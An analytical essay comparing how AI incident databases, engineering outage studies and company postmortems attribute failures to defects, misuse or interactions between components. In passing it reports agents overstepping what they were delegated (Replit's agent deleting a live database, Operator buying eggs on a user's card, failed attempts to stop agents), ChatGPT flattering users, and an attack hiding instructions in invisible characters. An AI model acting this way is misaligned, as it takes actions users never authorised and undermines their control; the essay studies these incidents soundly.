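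For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) collected 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They started with an earlier list of engineering failures, but so many incidents came from the way people had used the systems that they had to add new categories. Their final list has 14 "failure modes", and coders could assign as many as applied to each incident. Most incidents came from use, often malicious, and most harmed someone other than the user.

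The distinction between a problem of use and a problem of design depends partly on wording. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), which uses the same list of 14 modes, defines "unanticipated use" as a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use, although the name suggests something a user does. Under that definition, if a surprising but harmless-looking request leads to harm, the mistake is the developer's.

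*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) compares software developers' concerns with 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database. It defines a failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by an AI component that causes direct harm, and includes behaviour that an attacker deliberately provoked. Li and colleagues, who drew on the same database, would probably record some of these attacks as malicious use.

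### Mechanisms and intentions

Hoffmann uses a broader scheme that includes harm from systems that work. She derived six "mechanisms" from a non-random set of more than 200 incidents chosen by earlier researchers, then tested them on 200 incidents drawn at random from the AI Incident Database. Three involve intent to harm, whether by a developer who builds a system for that purpose, a user who misuses an ordinary system, or an attacker who interferes with one. The three unintentional mechanisms are AI failure, failure of human oversight, and integration harm, which is the category for the Starbucks case. An incident can involve several mechanisms.

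AI failure was by far the most common recorded cause, appearing in 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, or about 45 per cent. With a sample of this size, the figure for the whole database could plausibly be between 38 and 51 per cent, even if every incident was coded correctly.

In another 48 incidents, almost a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann could not tell from the public record whether someone had misused an ordinary system or used one designed for harm. An outsider who sees a fake pornographic video, for example, usually can't tell which model produced it. The distinction affects the repair because the developer of an ordinary image generator might add safeguards, whereas the developer of an app that "undresses" people in photographs wants it to do that.

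Not all of the 89 are clearly fixable defects. Hoffmann's definition of AI failure covers the Arkansas care algorithm, whose errors a programmer could correct, but also chatbots that threatened users or spread misinformation, and at least 11 wrongful arrests in the database that followed faulty facial recognition. Nobody may know how to completely patch the chatbot and facial recognition errors, and Hoffmann thinks some AI failures are probably inevitable even with strict rules. She recommends that deployers let people challenge a system's decisions and have a human review the case.

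Some fixable defects also fall outside the 89. If criminals had exploited the EchoLeak weakness in Microsoft's Copilot before the company fixed it, the incident would fit more obviously under attacks in Hoffmann's scheme. The sample could therefore contain fewer or more than 89 fixable defects.

In one of her examples of failed oversight, the cause a reader identifies can depend heavily on which mechanism they look at. Immigrants to Britain could prove their English by taking a test run by the company ETS, which used voice recognition to catch people sitting the test for others. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, but they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled visas based on these results and began deportations.

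Software that flags almost everyone as a suspect is plainly faulty, and the reviewers should have noticed. Better software would have prevented most of the harm, and so would reviewers who were willing to overrule the software's flags. Hoffmann's overlapping categories let a coder record both "AI failure" and "failure of human oversight" for the same incident. But separate totals for each mechanism don't show how many incidents needed two mechanisms together, so readers also need the combinations. Driver-assistance crashes pose the same problem because Hoffmann mentions them under both headings.

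MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, in which the model summarised the reports on each incident and recorded whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The model rated the severity of the harm in a separate request. In spot checks, its severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 per cent of incidents. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still advises treating its patterns as indicative.

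As of November 2026, the tracker classes about half of all incidents as intentional. This helps in deciding how much effort to put into fighting fraud, but it helps little in separating defects from interaction effects. The unintentional half would contain simple bugs alongside the Starbucks schedules and the British visa cases. Timing helps even less, since the tracker places only 2 per cent of incidents before deployment. A fault introduced in training usually harms someone only once the system is in use.

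The mix of incidents has also changed quickly. In March 2025 the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed 270 incidents under AI system safety, failures and limitations, and 157 under malicious actors and misuse. On the tracker, malicious actors are now the largest group, followed by system failures. Most of the malicious incidents involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Changes to the classifier may explain part of this shift. But a rise in deepfake scams would lower the share of system failures even if AI systems failed as often as before, so a percentage from 2025 may already be out of date.

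### Failures between people and agents

Wang and colleagues define a human-agent interaction failure as a breakdown in the exchange between a person and an agent that harms people who use or encounter the agent. They count a system as an agent if it takes in information, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards a user's goals, a definition that includes many chatbots.

The researchers searched both databases for 98 agent products, the databases' own "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against the linked news reports. They rejected 135 because no agent was involved, 52 because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 because the failure had not arisen in interaction with people, which left 695 incidents.

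Two of the researchers separately screened 50 candidates and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They also examined 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, all of which fitted the existing categories. At that rate the search missed about 230 incidents, so it probably found around three quarters of the relevant incidents in the databases.

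The researchers built the categories by describing what had broken down in 200 incidents, grouping the descriptions, and revising the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They then separately coded 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for the level of autonomy. Autonomy was "low" if a person took part in each step and "high" if the agent took the lead, with people only delegating, approving or watching. These good scores show that two people applied the definitions in the same way, but they could have done so even if the definitions missed the real cause.

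| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance: users can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Unclear agent role: users don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
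| Insufficient control: users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Delegated authority extends beyond its original purpose | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
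| No effective repair afterwards | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |

The numbers add up to more than 695 because an incident can have several modes (1.6 on average). In a typical boundary violation, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. The cases of unclear provenance include ChatGPT inventing articles and attributing them to real reporters at the *Guardian*.

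Every failure mode occurred at both levels of autonomy. Low-autonomy failures were more often bad answers that someone could still check or reject, while high-autonomy agents had often already acted, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database or Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service offline. "No timely intervention" applied to 22 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1 per cent of the others.

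Wang and colleagues argue from this that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how the deployer has set up the agent, and not only on the model. The egg purchase supports this well, because the same model could not have bought anything if it had permission only to report prices. But the evidence across the whole collection is weaker. The high-autonomy incidents mostly come from later years, when agents were also more capable, and no group of incidents has the same model and task but different set-ups. The researchers also developed their categories from a collection in which two thirds of incidents were low-autonomy, and they acknowledge that this partly explains why the high-autonomy cases needed no new category.

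Public incident databases don't support the conclusion that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of failure but not whether a failure occurs. They don't record the many sessions in which nothing went wrong, so we can't use them to tell whether agents fail less often when a person approves each step. Agents supervised this way may fail much less often and still appear in every row of the table.

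### One incident under several schemes

Of the 950 candidate cases in Wang and colleagues' study, 763 involved a real agent and an actual failure. They excluded 68 of these (9 per cent) because the failure had not arisen in interaction. The other 91 per cent count as interaction failures. In Hoffmann's sample, by contrast, 45 per cent of cases involved an AI failure.

Much of the gap between the two studies' findings comes from what the researchers were classifying. Hoffmann asked what set off the harm, and one possible answer was an error by the AI system. Wang and colleagues asked whether something had broken down between an agent and the people around it. An agent's error that harms someone who uses or meets it can fit both descriptions. The samples also differ, since Hoffmann's includes every kind of AI system and Wang and colleagues looked for agents by name. The gap therefore doesn't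 establish that agents have mostly interaction problems and other AI systems mostly technical ones.

An Asian student asked an image tool, Playground AI, to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Wang and colleagues list this as a boundary violation because she had not asked for those changes. It also fits Hoffmann's definition of an AI failure because the output was biased. A GMF annotator would probably choose "distributional bias", and MIT's tracker would presumably record the cause as unintentional. All of these labels are reasonable, but someone who saw only "boundary violation" would not guess that the model might need different training data.

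An incident involving Lovable, a tool that builds websites from written requests, is an even clearer case. Its agent wrote a login check with the logic reversed, so that it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 published applications had the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Wang and colleagues class this as a failure that went undetected, because nothing in the process of building and publishing caught it. The incident meets their definition of an interaction failure, but it also contains a simple defect that a programmer could fix in each application by correcting the check.

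The 91 per cent is therefore not the share of incidents caused by interaction effects. To measure that share, the coders would have had to judge what would have happened with a different model, platform or user. Hoffmann's coders didn't apply that test to the 89 AI failures either.

Which events a database counts can change the result just as much. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) assembled 487 records of agent-related events from security advisories, company disclosures, research and the press. In 92 of them, or 19 per cent, something went wrong without an attacker. Most of the other records, including EchoLeak, are weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated before anyone suffered harm. Counting only the 184 records with actual harm, 87 of which had no attacker, raises the share to 47 per cent.

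Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. They also acknowledge how much their counts depend on who publishes. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24 per cent involved actual harm. That share rose to 40 per cent when they removed the ten largest sources, because the collection then included demonstrations from fewer researchers.

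### What press reports leave out

Journalists can usually find out what a system did and who was harmed, but it is harder to learn what happened in between. Wang and colleagues point out that neither database has a field for the agent's level of autonomy, whether it had to ask permission, or how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm. New fields would help only if someone could fill them in. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for safety controls, but the sources had no information about them for 390 of the 487 records. A reader of those records can't tell whether a safeguard failed or never existed, and the two cases need different repairs.

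Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the public from facts that nobody can obtain. A company may know which version of a model gave a harmful answer and choose not to publish it. It may also be impossible for anyone to identify the version, because the company kept no log or someone destroyed it. Paeth and colleagues say the causal link itself may be impossible to establish. Editors can record that a source alleges such a link, but they can't rerun the event to test it.

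Missing details also affect how many incidents there are to classify. Reports on driver-assistance crashes often group a dozen or more accidents involving the same make of car. One driver may have crashed because the car braked for no reason and another because it misread a sign, but without technical details an editor can't tell the two causes apart. Paeth and colleagues have proposed listing near-identical cases as "variants" of a known incident. This would keep the database manageable, but a count of incidents would then give a single mistake the same weight as one repeated a million times.

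Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations, as families fell into debt and many children went into foster care. If a system changes several times over such a period, an investigator may need a different technical explanation for each version.

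Other harms are visible only across a whole population. In one incident in the database, YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Perhaps no single viewer suffered an injury that a reporter could describe, and any effect would depend on the viewers as well as the algorithm. Such interaction effects are probably among the hardest for a database built from press reports to capture.

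When press reports don't establish what harm occurred, coders have to make an assumption, and Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. This rule is consistent, but it means their data on harm partly describe what could have happened.

These gaps skew the records in different directions. Engineers catch many faults before anyone outside the company notices, so press-based records leave out many simple defects. They also leave out slow harms that never become news, many of which come from working systems in unsuitable settings. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is underrepresented for this reason, compared with the misuse of generative AI, which gets a lot of attention. Wang and colleagues expect their sources to favour severe outcomes, consumer products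 and English-language journalism. Nobody knows which of the missing groups is larger, so the true share of defects could be higher or lower than the recorded share.

Compulsory reporting would fill some of the gaps. Sidhu and colleagues compare the reporting forms that authorities have proposed. On the European Commission's form, reporters at first give only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the definite root cause for a final report. The OECD's form offers detailed causal categories from the start. Open questions can produce vague answers unless an investigation follows, while early categories encourage people to choose a cause before investigating. The Commission's approach seems better for finding causes, provided that reporters complete the final report.

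Whoever records an incident's cause will need logs, which contain users' private conversations. Removing names does not always protect those users, because researchers have shown that people can sometimes be identified from data that companies thought was anonymous. The evidence may also be spread over several firms. A developer knows how it trained the model, a cloud provider may hold the server records, and a deployer knows which instructions and permissions it added. Paeth and colleagues expect some information to be missing even when reporting is compulsory, because a company can't hand over records it never made.

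## What engineering logs of production failures show

Unlike journalists, engineers who run an AI service can read its logs, inspect its code, and undo the latest change to see whether a failure stops. Several research groups have classified by cause failures that engineers had already diagnosed, and most of the causes they report are faults in ordinary software, settings or hardware. But these studies leave out many failures that nobody could explain or repair, so they probably overstate how often a simple repair is enough.

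### Outages in one Google pipeline

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Such a pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, trains models on it and puts the updated models into use. They classified each outage by whether it involved machine learning and whether it involved running the pipeline on many machines at once. Most of the outages had more to do with coordinating the machines than with machine learning.

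The study's abstract gives no counts, and two later accounts of the study differ slightly. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 36, or 38 per cent. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, describes 30 per cent as "inherent to ML" and 40 per cent as "inherent to distributed systems". The difference between 38 and 30 per cent is only about seven outages, and "inherent" may be a stricter test than "related". On either figure, more than 60 per cent of the outages had causes other than machine learning.

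These figures don't measure how many outages came from a single faulty part. The causes in the course notes include both scheduler errors and data from several sources that the pipeline joined incorrectly. McGlohon, who also worked at Google, lists "unexpected / error-prone interactions between systems" among the usual causes that are not specific to machine learning. An outage unrelated to the model can therefore still arise from a combination of parts.

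The outages also happened before companies put chatbots into wide use. The course notes predict that ordinary software failures will make up a smaller share of outages as the tools for running machine learning improve. Later studies can't easily test this, because they sort causes into different categories.

### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft services that run language models for customers, such as Azure OpenAI. Its analysis of causes includes only high-severity incidents for which engineers had written a detailed root cause, and excludes false alarms. The paper omits the number of incidents because of company policy, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

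| Recorded cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Worn-out graphics chips process requests incorrectly |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bug | 21.5% | An upload tool accepts training data in the wrong format |
| Customer's use of the service | 14.1% | A customer leaves indexes out of queries, which overloads the processors |
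| Operator error | 12.7% | An operator uses expired credentials |

Two researchers labelled each incident with one cause. If several fitted, they chose the one most prominent in the record and in the engineers' discussion. Their agreement was very high (kappa 0.93), but they labelled the incidents in several rounds and reported the round with the best agreement, so the figure probably overstates how well they agreed.

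None of the five categories covers flaws in the trained model. Yet the main symptom in 14.5 per cent of incidents was invalid output, usually poor answers and sometimes a content filter that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Some of these incidents had nothing to do with the model's training. A faulty graphics chip can produce gibberish, as a software bug did in ChatGPT in February 2024. If the model was at fault, though, the people classifying incidents had to choose one of the five categories anyway. When a customer's "wrong usage" led to unexpected content, engineers would recommend rewording the prompt or switching to a more stable model. Such an incident would presumably be classified as a usage problem, though another investigator might call it a model flaw.

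How an incident ended often did not match its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6 per cent by changing code. In 15.2 per cent they rolled back a recent update, which gets rid of a new bug without anyone having to correct it. In 22.4 per cent they improvised, for example by limiting how many requests a heavy user could send, and another 19.7 per cent ended without intervention. Changes to settings, repairs to infrastructure, and fixes by customers or partners ended the rest. These figures describe how incidents ended and do not measure how often anyone removed the underlying cause.

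A rollback is still a practical but imperfect counterfactual test, because about a fifth of incidents ended by themselves. Like any such test, it can't show that the update was the only cause. Chen and colleagues attribute 6.4 per cent of incidents to configuration updates, which can fail because they are incompatible with settings elsewhere. In some of these cases, engineers could presumably have ended the incident by changing either the update or the settings it conflicted with.

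Chen and colleagues describe a single code change that fixed a problem caused by several parts in combination. Some characters are invisible on screen but readable by a language model, so an attacker could hide instructions in text that looks harmless, even though the characters, the display and the model were all working normally. Engineers added a few lines of code to delete these characters from a user's request.

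Customers, engineers and other people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in its other cloud services. Automated monitors caught the rest. The AI services relied more on human reports partly because nearly half of them were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. A monitor can easily count failed requests, but a request that returns a wrong answer looks successful. *ML Outage Fable* (Underwood, 2021) says that model quality is hard to monitor in machine learning generally, so the public is often the first to notice a problem.

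Even within Microsoft, the leading cause depends on how incidents are categorised. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 and attributed 60 per cent to the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs it to produce answers. Infrastructure accounted for 20 per cent, model configuration for 16 per cent and operational failures, such as badly set alerts, for 4 per cent. Chen and colleagues had no category for the engine. About 40 per cent of the engine failures were timeouts. These are arguably a symptom rather than a cause, since a request can time out because of a bug, a shortage of capacity or its own length.

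Some of these timeouts came from a mismatch between two working parts. On long requests, the model returned a valid answer, but only after the front end had timed out. Engineers kept the connection open by, for example, sending the answer in pieces as the model produced it. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72 per cent in February 2025 to 0.47 per cent in March. Two months of data from one customer can't rule out other explanations, but Ranganathan and colleagues report similar improvements for other customers. They count such cases as engine failures, although a longer time limit at the front end might also have prevented them.

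### Failures between components

Many AI products combine a language model with other components, such as a search system that finds documents for the model to use. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incidents in such systems, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Two researchers classified each incident by where the failure started. After reconciling their differences twice, they reached a kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.84.

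| Where the failure started | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: finding documents or data for the model | 38 | 25.3% |
| Generation: the model's writing | 31 | 20.7% |
| Tools: outside programs that the system calls | 29 | 19.3% |
| Orchestration: deciding what runs next | 28 | 18.7% |
| Integration: passing data between parts | 24 | 16.0% |

At one company, a document search system used an embedding model to convert documents and users' questions into lists of numbers, then compared the lists to find relevant documents. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a newer embedding model but left the old one in place for questions, so the two sets of numbers no longer matched. The system kept returning documents, most of them irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. Both embedding models worked, and using the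 same one for documents and questions would presumably have solved the problem.

Paul and Nandy describe failures like this as the defining reliability problem of such systems. However, their collection can't show how common interaction failures are among AI incidents generally. They included an incident only if the system had at least two interacting AI components, so an interaction failure was possible in every case, though an incident in such a system may still come from an ordinary fault in one component. They also required a documented root cause and either a user-visible effect or an alert that called in an engineer.

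In 34 per cent of the incidents, later components made one component's failure worse. This pattern, called "cascade amplification", is the closest measure in the logs of the share of incidents involving interactions. In one case, a tool returned badly formed data and the system kept retrying without a pause, running up $2,400 in charges over a weekend. Fixing the tool would have prevented these charges, but a limit on retries would also protect against other tools that fail in the same way.

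Paul and Nandy tested repairs by building a six-component system and deliberately introducing faults. Strict checks on the format of data passed between components reduced integration failures by 92 per cent. Checks on output quality caught 73 per cent of the failures in which the system kept running but its answers got worse. No single safeguard dealt with more than 40 per cent of the types of failure. These results support repairing the connections between components, but they come from one test system with faults the researchers chose.

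### Faults in agent software

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, looked at an earlier stage by studying the software that developers use to build and run agents. They gathered 13,602 bug reports and code changes from 40 public projects and analysed a random sample of 385, drawn in proportion from frameworks, libraries, tools and applications.

Half of the faults had one of two root causes. In a data schema mismatch (28 per cent), one part of a system passes data in a form that another doesn't expect, as when a language model's answer doesn't fit the format a program needs. In dependency drift (22 per cent), a change to an outside library breaks software that relies on it. The next most common causes were complicated state management (14 per cent), where parts of the software hold inconsistent records of what the agent has done, and changes in how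 programs must communicate with a model (12 per cent). These percentages are shares of 361 faults because the published root-cause counts add up to 24 fewer than the full sample.

Both leading causes concern how parts interact. A library's new version may work well, and the agent software may work well with the old version, but the two can fail together. Developers could usually solve the problem from one side, by changing their own code or specifying which version to install. This is good evidence that failures between parts can have simple repairs, but not of how often they do, because Shah and colleagues kept only reports with evidence of a resolution and removed user mistakes and faults that nobody could reproduce. Many of the faults were also far from being incidents. In about 17 per cent of those with a recorded symptom, the software failed to build or install, so no agent ran.

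Shah and colleagues also counted how often particular symptoms and causes occurred together. The table gives their five strongest links from a symptom to a cause, with each cause's overall share added for comparison.

| Symptom | Most closely linked cause | Faults with this symptom that had the cause | Cause's share of all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required library won't install | Dependency drift | 26 of 28 (93%) | 22% |
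| The software won't build | Dependency drift | 18 of 32 (56%) | 22% |
| The agent behaves strangely | State management | 12 of 24 (50%) | 14% |
| The agent can't get a response from its model | Changes in the model's interface | 10 of 22 (45%) | 12% |
| An error stops the program because nothing handles it | Poor passing on of errors | 19 of 45 (42%) | 8% |

Some of these links nearly restate the symptom. An unhandled error, for example, is almost by definition one that the software failed to deal with properly. The link for strange behaviour is more informative. In half of the cases where agents did things like repeat steps, lose track of a conversation or ignore their assigned role, the cause was in how the surrounding software kept track of the agent's work, although a news report would probably present such behaviour as the AI going wrong. There were only 24 cases, and Shah and colleagues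 caution that the links don't establish causation.

They also surveyed 145 developers, and most said the categories covered the faults they had encountered. However, one wrote that many failures are answers that look correct but are logically wrong, and another wrote that the biggest problems in multi-agent systems come from coordination between agents. Developers have less to put in a bug report when nothing crashes, so a sample of resolved reports probably underrepresents these failures.

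### Why the records favour repairable causes

An engineer on call usually starts with an alert and has to get the service working again quickly, so the ticket tends to describe what set off the alert and what ended it. Once the service is restored, there is less pressure to ask why nobody tested the faulty change, or why a small fault spread so far. Chen and colleagues found that engineers preferred quick measures such as rollbacks because a code fix takes longer to write, test and release.

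The researchers then filter the tickets again. Chen and colleagues required a detailed root cause, Paul and Nandy a documented one, and Shah and colleagues evidence of a resolution. Such filters are sensible because researchers can't classify an unknown cause. But failures that engineers can't explain probably include a larger share of model flaws and interaction effects, which are harder to reproduce than a wrong setting, so excluding them makes the remaining failures look more repairable than failures in general.

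Joint causes also go unrecorded if each record allows only one cause. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues chose whichever appeared first in the incident summary. In the earlier example of a flawed model and a risky setting, 26 of 30 incidents needed both. This rule would count all 26 as model flaws if the engineers happened to mention the model first, and as configuration problems if they mentioned the setting first.

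Harm outside the service is even less likely to reach the log. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly over many people, and depend on those people to report them. The Starbucks scheduler worked as intended, so it would have set off no alarm. Paul and Nandy also leave out organisational failures, such as having too few people on call, although they acknowledge that these interact with technical ones. Engineering logs are therefore useful for finding out why a service stopped working, but they are poor evidence of why people were harmed by a service that was working.

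Press-based counts, such as Hoffmann's 45 per cent for AI failures and Wang and colleagues' 91 per cent for interaction failures, have almost the opposite emphasis from the engineering studies, because they start from events that reached the news. Most of the incidents in the engineering studies would never make the news, and hardly any involve a named victim. Even when both kinds of source cover the same event, a newspaper may report that a chatbot talked nonsense, while the company's engineers record an error in its arithmetic. Averaging the two sets of figures wouldn't give the true share of defects, because neither is a sample of all AI incidents.

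### A log that asks for several causes

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a personal assistant that Wu runs using several language models and about 40 scheduled jobs. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while passing every automated check. Before any repair, each postmortem had to name several causes: a trigger that started the failure, an "amplifier" that spread it and a "concealer" that hid it until someone noticed.

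In one incident, a malformed character in text from the web cut a request short, and the system received an error message. A logging function put that message where the next step expected research notes. A language model asked to find patterns in the notes then wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the assistant sent it to Wu as a routine report. An investigator who had to name a single cause might blame the character, the logging function or the model for inventing a crisis. Wu made several changes and considers the decisive one to be sending log messages somewhere the model would not read them.

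Another incident left the assistant silent for 13 hours. The agent had saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software treated any text in this file as an instruction to the model to reply with a short code when nothing needed attention. It then removed the code before sending the reply, so users received nothing, although every part worked as designed. Wu prevented a recurrence by stopping the agent from writing to files with a special meaning to the software.

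Nearly every incident had all three kinds of cause, partly because the form required them. Wu had no independent coders to check the classifications, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped write both the postmortems and the paper. The incidents come from one system and include only failures that its checks had missed, which helps explain why a person reading the output discovered about 70 per cent of them.

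The outcomes of the repairs are more useful evidence. Wu reports that every failure that recurred did so after a repair that addressed only its trigger. In one case, Wu corrected a script that lacked a line it needed to load another piece of code. The correction fixed that script, but two days later an automated tool introduced the same omission into eight others.

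## What company postmortems say about chatbot failures

Wu's 22 incidents affected one person's assistant. When a chatbot with millions of users fails, the company that runs it sometimes publishes a postmortem. The company decides which findings to publish and what to call the cause. In 2025, Anthropic blamed three bugs for poor answers from its Claude models, OpenAI described a combination of changes that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and xAI blamed outdated instructions for antisemitic posts by its chatbot, Grok.

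### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic attributed this to "infrastructure bugs alone", meaning faults in the software and settings that run its models. It said it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day.

| Fault | Models affected | When | What ended it |
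|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August | Corrected routing, introduced from 4 September |
| A wrong setting made very unlikely words probable | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | From 25 August | Rollback, complete by 2 September |
| A faulty shortcut sometimes dropped the most likely word | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August | Rollbacks on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

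The routing bug at first sent about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent were misrouted. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

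A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many requests. If every message had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of going to the wrong server, about 30 per cent of users would have had at least one message misrouted after sending 44 each (1 − 0.992^44 ≈ 0.30). The real chances were not independent, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. Some users were therefore affected much more than others.

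The second bug could put a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic did not report what share of requests this bug or the third affected.

The third bug affected how Anthropic's software picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) from those with the highest probabilities. The model calculated these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code for Google's TPU chips, converted some operations to 32-bit to make them faster. Two operations could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the token it should have ranked first. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding an error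 in "approximate top-k", a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly, which occasionally returned completely wrong results.

All three are fixable defects, but two caused most of their damage in combination with something else. Misrouting reached 16 per cent because of both the routing bug and the traffic change, and undoing either would have removed most of the misrouting in that hour. The shortcut had been faulty for some time, but the fault mattered only after engineers removed what Wu would call its concealer. The earlier precision mismatch was closer to an interaction effect. Anthropic eventually found that the compiler's conversion was expected behaviour, so both parts had been working as designed but were incompatible.

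The overlap between the bugs delayed the diagnosis. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different services, and many users saw nothing wrong, so the reports looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with a seemingly ordinary traffic change. The third bug could come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which protected users but kept the engineers from seeing many of the failures.

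The evidence for the diagnosis is good, since undoing the changes ended the faults and the engineers could reproduce the top-k error in a few lines of code. The evidence is weaker for the claim that bugs "alone" explain the complaints. The engineers could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the change there only as a precaution. Todd Underwood, a co-author of the Google outage study who had become Anthropic's head of reliability, said that separate capacity and reliability problems had also troubled the service for much of July and August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports his remark and a criticism from the software engineer Mike Hearn. Hearn noticed an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) and thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluating the model's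 answers. An investigator who agreed with him would trace the causes further back, to how the company tests its software.

### Mixed causes in coding tools

A later Anthropic postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), also names three causes, but they are of different kinds. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its own tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, though most kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The medium setting suited people who disliked waiting but not people with hard problems. Nothing had malfunctioned, and restoring the old default fixed the problem.

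The second cause was a bug in how Claude Code deleted old reasoning. It was supposed to do this once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it did it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic places the bug "at the intersection of" three parts of its system, but it was still a defect that engineers could fix, and they did so on 10 April.

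On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Engineers later ran a proper counterfactual test, removing lines from Claude's instructions to measure the effect of each. They used a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the length limits had lowered performance by 3 per cent for two models. Removing the limits was enough to fix the problem in practice. Anthropic says the limits caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions, but it published no results for the different combinations, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from the interaction.

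Anthropic wrote in the same postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is true of the trained models, but in March the company had knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence from the product in exchange for speed. Users who are getting worse code have little reason to care whether the model or the product changed.

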